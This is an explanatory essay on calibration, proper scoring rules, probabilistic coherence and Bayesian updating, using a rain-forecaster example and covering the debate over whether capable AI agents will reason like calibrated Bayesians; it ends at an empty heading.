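# Calibration, Bayesian reasoning and general capability in AI systems

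## What calibration, coherence and Bayesian updating are

Probability theory prescribes how degrees of confidence should fit together and how they should change with new evidence. Researchers dispute whether a highly capable AI system must follow those prescriptions, and whether its probabilities must also match how often it is right. One view is that it must, more or less, because incoherent or overconfident judgement makes an agent lose things it wants. A process strong enough to produce a very capable agent should therefore also remove such errors. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, presents this argument as it applies to incoherence. The other view is that giving good probabilities is one skill among many. A system could write excellent software from knowledge and practice and still badly misjudge its own chances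 of success in many domains.

"Coherent", "Bayesian" and "calibrated" describe different properties, and a forecaster can have one and lack another, but people in this dispute often use the words interchangeably.

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is a property of a set of forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, nobody can tell from that day alone whether 30% was a good estimate. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the usual test. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when the forecast was about 30%, and the proportions also match for every other value the forecaster uses.

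Two forecasters predict rain in a town where it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 30% every day and is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of those days. Forecaster B says 90% on 30 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 70 days B says 10%, and it rains on 6 of them. B is slightly miscalibrated, because it rains on 80% of the days with a 90% forecast and 8.6% of the days with a 10% forecast.

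Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should still listen to B. A could have written all hundred forecasts in advance from the town's rainfall records. Dawid notes the same thing about a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, whose calibration is not enough to make the forecasts good. (Theorists have since proved something stranger: a forecaster who randomises in the right way can become calibrated on any sequence of events while knowing nothing about what produces it.)

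Unlike A, B has resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate cases that turn out true from those that turn out false. B divides the days into one group in which 80% were wet and another in which 8.6% were wet, while A puts them all in a single group.

Machine-learning researchers often summarise calibration in a single number, the expected calibration error. They group answers by similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. When B's forecasts are grouped by stated chance of rain, the gaps are 10 points on 30 days and 1.4 points on 70 days, so the weighted average is about 4 points, or 0.04. A gets a perfect 0, so this measure ranks A above B even though A's forecasts are useless.

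The result also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. If each forecast is treated as an answer, "rain" or "dry", B gives every answer with 90% confidence and gets 88 of the 100 right. All the answers then belong to one group, with a gap of 2 points between confidence and accuracy. The expected calibration error falls to 0.02 because B's overconfidence about wet days and slight underconfidence about dry ones partly cancel. Overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds average accuracy on a given set of questions, so B is overconfident by 2 points.

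### Scoring rules and Murphy's decomposition

A score that rewards resolution as well as calibration must be calculated by comparing each forecast with its outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A's squared error is 0.49 on each of the 30 wet days and 0.09 on each of the 70 dry days, for an average of 0.21. B's is 0.01 on each of the 88 days when the forecast favored the actual outcome and 0.81 on each of the other 12, for an average of 0.106.

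Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* and worked an example with the same frequency of rain, 3 wet occasions in 10. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 in his paper, twice A's figure, because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", while the common form for yes-or-no questions counts only one of them. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

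Brier wanted a score that would never tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they thought. Statisticians call a score with that property a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $p$ and reports $q$. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot change the term $p(1-p)$, and the squared gap is zero only when $q = p$, so an honest report has the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. For someone who believes 70%, reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 100% has an expected score of 0.30. If the rule used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, those expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, and forecasters would do best by exaggerating.

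Log loss is the other proper scoring rule that matters for language models, because they are first trained on it. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 90% on the true outcome has a loss of 0.105, and a forecast of 10% has a loss of 2.3. A forecast of zero on the true outcome has an infinite loss, whereas the Brier score for a single forecast can never exceed 1. A's log loss is 0.611 and B's is 0.369.

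Murphy showed in 1973, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts, that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $f_k$ is a value the forecaster uses, $w_k$ is the share of days on which the forecaster uses it, $o_k$ is the frequency of rain on those days, and $\bar{o}$ is the overall frequency of rain. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a large value is bad despite the name. Resolution measures how far the frequency of rain in each pile differs from the town's average. Uncertainty depends only on the weather and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster in the town.

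For B, reliability is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.086)², or 0.003. Resolution is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.3)², or 0.107. The score is 0.003 − 0.107 + 0.21 = 0.106, as before.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0.003 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.106 | 0.369 |
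| B with a corrected scale: 80% or 8.6% | 0 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.103 | 0.355 |

The bottom row replaces each of B's numbers with the frequency that followed it. This correction requires only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and it improves the Brier score by 0.003. B's ability to tell wet days from dry ones improved the score by about 34 times as much, and rescaling A's forecasts would not give A this ability. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes a related measure, the Brier skill score, which is the share of the uncertainty that a forecaster removes. A's skill score is zero and B's is about 0.50.

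In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) extended the decomposition to every strictly proper score (one that only the honest report optimises), including log loss. He also proved that the corrected forecast in the bottom row achieves the best expected score possible from B's forecasts alone. But he cautions that proper scores guarantee no particular ranking between miscalibrated forecasters. For example, if B rounds 90% up to 100% and 10% down to 0%, B's Brier score becomes 0.12, which is still much better than A's, but B's log loss becomes infinite, which is worse than A's.

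### Coherence

Coherence means that probabilities are consistent with one another. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the requirements for a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. No possibility may have a negative probability, the probabilities must sum to 1, and the probability of any claim must equal the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it holds. Someone who gives 75% to a claim and 30% to its negation breaks these rules, because the two total 105%, and would accept a pair of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

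None of the rules depends on the weather or anything else outside the forecaster's head. A forecaster who announces a 95% chance of rain and a 5% chance of dry weather every morning is coherent, but has a Brier score of 0.63 in the example town.

A forecaster can also be calibrated without being coherent, though this is less obvious. Suppose a forecaster checks the radar when asked "Will it rain?" and the almanac when asked "Will it stay dry?" The forecaster answers the rain question with the corrected version of B's answers, 80% on 30 days and 8.6% on the other 70, and always answers the dry question with 70%. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. But the two probabilities add up to 150% on the 30 days and about 79% on the other 70, so the forecaster is incoherent every day. A language model could realistically do the same, because its answer can shift with the wording of a question.

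### Bayesian updating

Coherence constrains probabilities at one moment. Bayesian updating is a rule for changing them. Write $H$ for a hypothesis and $E$ for new evidence; Bayes' theorem gives the probability of $H$ once $E$ is known:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The starting value $P(H)$ is the prior, and the result is the posterior.

Suppose a neighbour knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and then hears B say 90%. B says 90% on 24 of the 30 wet days, a rate of 0.8, and on 6 of the 70 dry days, a rate of 0.086. The neighbour's posterior probability of rain should be (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.086 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 80%, not the 90% that B stated.

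*Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation without a formula, as setting the probability of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Hearing "90%" rules out the 70 days on which B says 10%. That leaves 24 wet days and 6 dry ones, and scaling keeps their ratio at four to one. Many people find odds easiest to work with. The neighbour starts at 3 to 7 for rain, multiplies by the likelihood ratio (0.8 divided by 0.086, about 9.3), and arrives at 4 to 1.

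Bayes' theorem determines how to update a prior, but not which prior to start with. A visitor from a desert who starts with a 3% chance of rain and hears the same forecast correctly updates to 22%, which is still far too low because it rains on 80% of such mornings in this town. Philosophers disagree about what conditions a prior should meet. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further conditions, such as spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

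### Reading a language model's confidence

A weather forecaster announces a number. With a language model, a researcher first has to decide where to look for one.

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then turn it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent through post-training, which uses example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for completing tasks. Base training scores the model's probabilities at every token with log loss, a proper scoring rule, but a reward for a preferred answer or a completed task need not score any probability.

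The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, A, B, C or D, so the probability of that token is the model's confidence in the answer. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the capital of France as an example. A model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of any one wording is a poor estimate of the probability of the answer they share.

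Nakkiran and colleagues therefore ask the model the same question many times, use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears. If 7 of 10 replies are reduced to "Paris", 2 to "Rome" and 1 to "Berlin", the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated in this sense if, among all questions where the most common answer makes up 70% of the samples, that answer is right 70% of the time.

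The last way to measure a model's confidence is to ask how sure it is and use the number it states. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that this works even on models whose internals outsiders cannot see. But the stated number is also generated text. A model can answer "Paris" in all ten samples and still write that it is 70% sure, because nothing in how it generates text forces the two figures to agree. A finding about whether a model is calibrated always concerns one of these measures.

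Yang and colleagues also ask what event a model's confidence refers to. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. The ideal confidence in one completed attempt is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while the ideal confidence in the model's ability to solve the problem is 0.6. A stated confidence of 60% is therefore perfect as a measure of ability, but its expected Brier score on single attempts is 0.24, the variance of an outcome that is correct 60% of the time.

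The difference matters in practice. Yang and colleagues predicted whether at least one of 64 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B would succeed on each of a set of mathematics problems. Using the correctness of one sampled answer as the predictor gave a mean squared error of 0.154. A linear probe, a simple predictor that they trained on the model's internal activations to estimate its success rate, reduced the error to 0.013.

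### Three separate claims

The claim that capable systems reason like Bayesians can be about their behaviour, their mechanism or their accuracy, and evidence for one version of the claim is not evidence for the others.

As a claim about behaviour, coherence means that a capable system's answers and choices do not contradict one another in ways that leave it worse off. An Arbital article defends a qualified form of this claim. Exact coherence takes more computation than any real agent has, so the article predicts only that people will be unable to name in advance a large violation that a highly optimized agent will commit. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing any right answers, by asking a system related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent.

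As a claim about mechanism, it means that the system computes Bayesian updates internally, with something acting as a prior and something as a likelihood. Coherent behaviour does not require this. The corrected version of B gives 80% on some mornings and 8.6% on others, which are the posteriors from Bayes' theorem, but it could be reading them from a two-line table of past frequencies without calculating anything. Correct outputs on familiar cases are therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the system. A better test is to try new combinations of prior and evidence, which no table could already contain, or to inspect the system's internals directly.

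The claim about accuracy is that the system's probabilities are calibrated across domains. Whether they are depends on facts outside the system. The visitor from the desert is coherent and updates correctly but is badly miscalibrated. The words "across domains" matter because calibration is always relative to some distribution of questions, as Nakkiran and colleagues stress. Suppose a system gives 200 answers with 80% confidence each, and gets 95 of 100 right in law and 65 of 100 right in chemistry. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, with 160 correct out of 200, but a lawyer who relies on its stated confidence will trust it 15 points too little, and a chemist will trust it 15 points too much.

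## The case that powerful agents will reason like Bayesians

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long been the best-known advocate of this view. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, he argues that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must contain at least one process with a roughly Bayesian structure, even if the mind doesn't appear to reason statistically.

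The argument comes from thermodynamics. Mutual information measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. If a mind starts with no mutual information with some part of its surroundings and later has 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, it must have met evidence and moved its beliefs in the direction Bayes' theorem prescribes. Becoming accurate without evidence would be as improbable as a glass of hot water turning itself into ice cubes and electricity. Yudkowsky compares this to a wheel that keeps spinning with no visible source of power, which would lead anyone who saw it to look for a hidden battery.

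This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The mind only has to process some of its evidence in the right direction on some occasions, "however inefficiently". Mutual information also does not depend on how the signals are labelled. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high carries as much information about the temperature as an accurate one. Likewise, if forecaster B said 99% whenever B now says 90%, the forecasts would carry as much information about rain but would be worse calibrated. So a mind with Bayes-structure in this sense must have some resolution, but it need not be calibrated. Yudkowsky himself warns that knowing a form of cognition is Bayesian is not much help without knowing how it is Bayesian.

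### Laws and tools

Many statisticians would object that Bayesian methods are one set of techniques among many, and that a good practitioner picks whichever suits the problem. Yudkowsky replies in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* that Bayes' theorem is also a law, and that a law can set a standard for tools without being a tool itself.

His example is a maze. Every maze that has a way through has a shortest path, but someone standing at a junction cannot just decide to take it. A sensible tool is the left-hand rule, which means keeping a hand on the left wall while walking. It needs almost no memory and works whenever walls connect the entrance to the exit. A walker using this rule may be right to ignore a true tip that the right-hand turn is shorter, because breaking the rule once can leave the walker circling an isolated block of walls forever. The shortest path still exists, and it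 gives people a reason to look for a better tool, such as a phone app that maps the maze.

The corresponding law for beliefs is that no other way of revising them on the same evidence has a better expected score than Bayesian updating. On mornings when B says 90%, the neighbour who updates to 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Copying B's 90% would give 0.17, and keeping the prior of 30% would give 0.41. But this expectation depends on the prior. The visitor from the desert, who starts from a lower prior and updates just as correctly to 22%, expects to do well but scores about 0.5 on average.

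Yudkowsky also compares Bayesian updating to the Carnot cycle, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics. Nobody can build a Carnot engine and no real engine can be more efficient, but engineers can find what to improve in an engine by looking at where it falls short of the ideal. On this view, a powerful AI system doesn't have to run Bayes' theorem as a procedure, just as a good engine doesn't have to be a Carnot engine. *Agency and Coherence* quotes him telling Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubts that such ideals predict much about real systems, that a bounded system can be powerful because its pieces imperfectly shadow a higher structure.

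Yudkowsky appeals to a family of theorems to explain why probability theory in particular should be the law for degrees of confidence.

### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and a ticket on either one pays a dollar if it turns out true. The agent thinks 60 cents is a fair price for each ticket, so it buys both for $1.20 and collects exactly one dollar. If the probabilities are both 0.4, a bookie instead buys both tickets from the agent for 80 cents, and the agent then owes a dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses a smaller error, 0.51 and 0.51, which costs the agent two cents on each pair of tickets, and a bookie can sell as many pairs as the agent will buy.

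*On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) separates the argument into three premises. Ramsey's Thesis connects an agent's confidence in a claim with the price it should pay for a bet on it. The Dutch Book Theorem states that if an agent's probabilities break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The Domination Thesis holds that probabilities are irrational if they require choices certain to leave the agent worse off.

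The converse of the theorem also holds, as *dutch book arguments and consistency* explains. If an agent's prices are the values of a probability function, every ticket has an expected profit of zero under that function, and so does every combination of tickets. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative expected profit, so no such combination exists.

Ramsey's Thesis is the easiest premise to doubt. Real bookmakers do not buy and sell at the same price, and a sensible agent is wary of anyone eager to bet with it, because that person may know something it doesn't. Yudkowsky raises these doubts himself in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) and replaces the money with apples. Someone who gives 60% to heads and 70% to tails can trade one apple now for 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. They value this trade at 0.6 ×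 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and are certain to lose 0.2 apples. This version involves no bookmaker, but it assumes an agent that already multiplies values by its degrees of confidence.

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points to a different weakness. The argument depends on connecting beliefs to preferences, and preferences do not clearly belong to the study of what one should believe. This is a serious problem for philosophers, but it matters less for a prediction about AI, because a system that acts on its confidence can lose resources whether or not the loss counts as a fault in its beliefs.

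The argument extends to conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that pays 60 cents for a ticket on one event and 70 cents for a ticket on a second event, with the 70 cents refunded if the first event does not happen. To be consistent, the agent should price a ticket on both events at 42 cents, but it sells one for 20 cents. It loses 40 cents if the first event does not happen and 10 cents if it does, whether or not the second event happens.

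These prices are all set at one moment, but Bayesian updating is a rule for changing probabilities later, when evidence arrives. *dutch book arguments and consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with noticing this gap in 1967. As long as an agent's new probabilities are coherent, no set of bets at the new prices guarantees a loss, even if the agent ignored the evidence.

A bookie has to trade at two different times to exploit bad updating. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a case with three wagers. The agent first sells the bookie, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, but the sale is void unless a certain piece of evidence turns up. If it does, the agent's confidence in the claim will rise to 60%, so the bookie can then sell the agent a matching ticket for 60 cents. The payouts cancel and the agent loses 10 cents. In the third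 wager, a side bet, the agent pays 2 cents to receive 10 if the evidence turns up, which makes the total loss exactly 2 cents in every case. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, proves that a form of Bayesian updating is the only rule that avoids such losses in certain learning situations, including some where the agent had given the evidence a probability of zero.

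These results assume that the bookie knows in advance how the agent will respond to the evidence. The bookie can't plan bets this way against an agent that revises its beliefs without following any rule.

### Cox's theorem

Cox's theorem (1946) does without bets and losses. It starts from any system that gives each claim a real number for how believable the claim is, and puts conditions on how those numbers depend on one another. The believability of "rain and wind" may depend only on the believability of rain and on the believability of wind given rain. The believability of "no rain" may depend only on that of rain. If $F$ is the function that combines two numbers into the number for a conjunction, it must also give the same answer however one groups three claims:

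$$F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z))$$

If $F$ satisfies this equation and some further assumptions hold, such as continuity, the numbers can be rescaled so that $F$ multiplies them and the numbers for a claim and its negation sum to 1.

Halpern stresses in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that the theorem doesn't establish that the original numbers are probabilities, only that they are isomorphic to probabilities, meaning that each one can be rescaled into a probability and back. Someone who reports 0.49 for rain and 0.09 for no rain looks incoherent, but if that person always reports the square of a probability, the underlying probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A bookie could still make money from this person by treating the reported numbers as betting prices.

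In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011), Halpern also constructs a system of beliefs over a finite set of possibilities that meets Cox's conditions, and even stronger ones, yet cannot be rescaled into probabilities. The equation for $F$ determines the function only if it holds for a continuous range of values. An agent with finitely many claims to consider uses finitely many values, which leaves $F$ unconstrained between them. This problem applies to every real agent, because every real agent has a finite memory. Halpern examines several sets of extra assumptions that repair the theorem and judges all of them rather strong and arguably not natural.

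Some people also question the demand for a single number per claim and would prefer to report a range, such as 20% to 40%, when evidence is thin. *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009) defends the single number by arguing that the aim is to rank claims by how strongly it is rational to believe them, and that real numbers provide this ranking. Cox's theorem does not apply to an agent that declines to rank some pairs of claims.

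### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky calls Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the real argument for weighing outcomes by probabilities, but says he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. A small case still illustrates the idea.

Suppose the neighbour hears B's forecast each morning and then decides whether to carry an umbrella. Getting soaked is a loss of 4 units, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1, and the other outcomes involve no loss. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on both kinds of day and better on at least one. Wald showed that, in a simple finite setting like this one, every undominated policy is the best policy for some prior. An agent that started with that prior, updated by Bayes' theorem and minimised its expected loss would make the same decisions.

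| Policy | Average cost on a wet day | Average cost on a dry day | Priors for rain that make it best | Total cost over the town's 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0 | 1 | above 53% | 70 |
| Carry when B says 90% | 0.8 | 0.086 | 2.6% to 53% | 30 |
| Never carry | 4 | 0 | below 2.6% | 120 |
| Toss a coin | 2 | 0.5 | none | 95 |

Tossing a coin illustrates the theorem, because it does worse than following B on both wet and dry days and no prior makes it the best choice. Never carrying an umbrella passes the test, although it does worse over the hundred days than tossing a coin. Nothing beats it on dry days, so it is the right policy for someone nearly certain that it will not rain. The theorem doesn't rule out that belief, even though the belief is wrong about the town's weather.

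The table also shows that behaviour reveals little about a prior. The neighbour with a prior of 30% and the desert visitor with a prior of 3% both follow B every morning.

The theorem assumes that losses already have numerical values, which presupposes a scale of preferences. It also assumes that the list of possible states is complete and that the probability of each observation in each state is specified. The simplest version also assumes that the agent can choose randomly among policies.

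Yudkowsky likens the theorems to spotlights that all shine on the same mathematical structure, and he sees no rival to probability theory with comparable support. Together, the theorems make a stronger argument than any one of them does alone. Someone who refuses to bet avoids the Dutch book argument but still has to answer Cox's theorem, and someone who rejects Cox's use of a single number for plausibility still has to explain what they gain from a dominated policy. However, the theorems share a weakness because they describe a reasoner that knows every logical relation among its claims. Strict coherence requires such a reasoner to give a probability of 1 to every mathematical theorem, including those that nobody has proved. No physical machine can meet that standard, so predictions about actual AI systems have to describe how they fall short of it.

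### From the theorems to a prediction

Yudkowsky makes that prediction in the Arbital article on optimized agents. He begins by arguing that an agent with incoherent probabilities, ones that break the axioms, will in some circumstances do something that leaves it plainly worse off. His worked examples mostly concern preferences, where philosophers dispute whether the analogous rules hold, but the same reasoning applies to an agent whose probabilities lead it to pay $1.20 for $1.

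He then argues that optimization tends to remove this kind of waste. An agent that notices it keeps losing money on such tickets may change how it prices them, or its programmers may notice and retrain it. A training process that rewards success will reinforce policies that waste less. Nobody has to know what a Dutch book is or care about rationality, because each loss is easy to fix on its own.

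This cannot remove all incoherence, because coherence takes computation. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical conjecture is, and it answers 40%. They then ask how likely it is that the conjecture and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma happens to be the key to a proof, so after thinking about it, the agent answers 55%. These answers are incoherent, because a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts and the agent has received no new evidence from outside. But no one would call the agent stupid for changing its estimate after more thought.

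Yudkowsky considers two ways to save the claim. The first is that advanced agents may strictly obey some standard of rationality for limited reasoners, including a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. He finds this plausible but admits a large gap, because nobody has worked out the standard. For practical purposes, he therefore relies mainly on the second, that people will be unable to predict a large incoherence. If an incoherence is simple enough for a person to foresee, the agent can find it too, and if it is large enough for people to care about, it harms the agent enough to be worth fixing. He then concludes, in a step he calls implicit, that if people can't predict any incoherence in an agent, they should reason about it as if it were coherent.

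I would question the inference from "a person can foresee it" to "the agent can find it". It holds for an agent that examines its own judgements as well as an outsider could.

 A system could be excellent at mathematics or trading and have no such habit.

### The loopholes

Yudkowsky lists several ways the prediction could fail. In one, a particular kind of training is strong enough to produce a very advanced agent but is certain to leave some form of incoherence uncorrected. The agent would also have to miss this incoherence when improving itself, or it would remove it later.

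Other incoherences may do no harm. The forecaster who answers "Will it rain?" from the radar and "Will it stay dry?" from the almanac loses nothing if nobody ever acts on both answers together. Correcting such an error might not be worth even a tiny amount of computing power, and people might be able to predict it. They would gain nothing from the prediction, since an incoherence is harmless only if no one can use it to leave the agent worse off.

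Yudkowsky also expects that at least some of the enormous number of possible mind designs are highly optimized and still depart systematically from anything Bayesian. He allows that something better than probability theory may exist, since people have not been looking for long.

The loophole closest to current practice is brute force. Developers might apply a huge amount of computing power to a fixed set of algorithms and then prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. The system could be powerful without having gone through the kind of optimization that the argument requires. Language models partly fit this description. Their developers spend enormous computing power on known algorithms, but training is itself an optimization process and removes the errors it penalises. Yudkowsky concludes that a safety plan should not depend on an advanced agent becoming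 coherent unless the plan has other safeguards.

### Epistemic efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* goes beyond coherence to accuracy. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer in some domain if the observer cannot predict the direction of the agent's errors there. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but nobody should expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to find the bias and would correct for it.

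The idea of an efficient agent is modeled on the stock market. Share prices are often wrong and sometimes change sharply when the errors are corrected, but hardly anyone can reliably predict 10% moves in the shares of large companies a month ahead. People are rightly suspicious of anyone who claims to have a method, and an efficient agent's estimates would deserve at least as much deference as market prices.

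If an agent's probabilities are efficient relative to an observer, they are also calibrated as far as that observer can tell. Forecaster B is not efficient relative to anyone who has kept B's record, because that person can predict that it will rain on only about 80% of the days when B forecasts a 90% chance. The Dutch book argument does not show that powerful agents will be efficient, because it concerns only coherence. That claim rests on the assumption that a sufficiently powerful agent can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people have.

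One commenter below the article tries to prove the claim. The proof assumes that an AI system never knowingly keeps a bias, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors left in its own predictions. If people could predict such an error, the superintelligence could too, and it would already have corrected it. The proof is valid, but it rests almost entirely on the second assumption, which defines the agent as having the skill of predicting its own errors. The dispute is about whether a system that is better than people at most things has that particular skill.

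Another commenter objects that efficiency means roughly "smarter in every way", while most discussion concerns systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter adds that neither a system's economic value nor its danger changes sharply when it becomes efficient. Someone replies that efficiency is plausible given enough cognitive power, but concedes that people often assume it when their conclusion requires much less.

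### How strong the pressure is

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, accepts that incoherence creates a pressure towards coherence, but gives four conditions for that pressure to have any effect. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must respond to the loss by becoming coherent, rather than by deciding that a series of individually good trades must have been good overall. And it must be able to alter itself. An outside party with power over the agent, such as its developer, could meet similar conditions instead.

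Grace writes about preferences, but the same conditions apply to probabilities, where the hard one to meet is detecting contradictions. An agent can easily compare its answers to "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" But an agent with opinions on a million claims has about 500 billion pairs to compare, and many contradictions appear only when three or more claims are considered together. Grace concludes that the pressure toward consistency exists but may be too weak to matter in many cases.

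In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines the bolder argument that AI systems at least as capable as people will act as if they maximise expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. He rejects all three of its premises. One objection concerns an axiom about preferences for which nobody has found a true exploitation argument. Another objection, to the premise that such systems will avoid exploitation, also applies to probabilities.

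Bales observes that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that nobody attempts. Somebody has to know about the agent's inconsistency, want to exploit it and be in a position to do so. Most exploitation doesn't depend on inconsistency at all. Fraudsters supply false information, and skilled investors profit from people who understand the market less well. An agent with perfectly coherent probabilities but a poor understanding of shares will still lose money to them.

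Coherence also takes computation and developer effort. Deciding exactly as expected utility theory requires is computationally intractable once an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, though approximations may be feasible. Developers who work on making an agent's judgements consistent could instead teach it about financial markets, which may protect it better.

Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation pushes advanced systems towards coherence, most of all in situations they often meet and where that risk is serious. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky's own position is more nuanced than the argument he attacks, and the two end up fairly close. Yudkowsky already exempts harmless incoherence, and this exemption covers a great deal if Bales is right that exploitation is rare and coherence takes a lot of resources. A system that trades all day in a prediction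 market would probably learn to give consistent prices to opposite outcomes, but it might contradict itself about medieval trade routes for years because doing so never harmed it.

Bales's remaining objection is that we can predict too little from the conclusion. Any behaviour maximises expected utility for some choice of probabilities and utilities. Someone who never carries an umbrella, for example, may think rain almost impossible or may not mind getting wet. To predict anything, we must limit which utilities the agent could have, and Bales adds in a note that we must restrict its probabilities too. He suggests one might argue that powerful agents will be fairly well calibrated. That would be a separate argument, because avoiding exploitation requires only coherence, not calibration.

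## Whether a coherent agent must also be calibrated

A coherent agent need not be calibrated. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads on each independent toss, but the coin is fair. The agent gives heads 90% and tails 10%, so no Dutch book can exploit it. It also updates correctly, but it gave every other hypothesis a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. After a million tosses, about half of them heads, it still gives heads 90%.

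The agent's average Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. But no single toss contradicts its forecasts, because it gave tails a 10% chance each time and never ruled it out.

Dawid works out what happens if the agent starts with a uniform prior instead, treating every bias from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After $n$ tosses with $r$ heads, its probability of heads on the next toss is

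$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}.$$

The agent's forecast for heads starts at 50%, rises to 67% if the first toss lands heads, and is 52% after 52 heads in 100 tosses. With more tosses, it approaches the frequency of heads, whatever that is.

An agent with a badly wrong prior can still recover, as long as the prior does not rule out the truth. Suppose the agent assigns a 99.9% probability to the coin landing heads 90% of the time and 0.1% to the coin being fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the biased coin by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), and each tail multiplies them by 0.2, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 0.36. After 7 heads and 7 tails, the agent thinks the coin is more likely fair than biased, and after 10 of each it is 96% sure the coin is fair. If it had started with a one-in-a-million chance that the coin was fair, it would have needed 28 evenly split tosses to consider fair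 more likely.

The uniform prior allows for any bias in the coin, but it assumes that the tosses are independent. Suppose the agent uses it to forecast rain in a place where rain follows 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days. Half of all days are wet, so the agent eventually forecasts about 50% every day. It is calibrated overall, but its forecasts for days after rain are 30 points too low. Dawid makes the same point about weather that depends on the previous day.

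### What a coherent forecaster expects of itself

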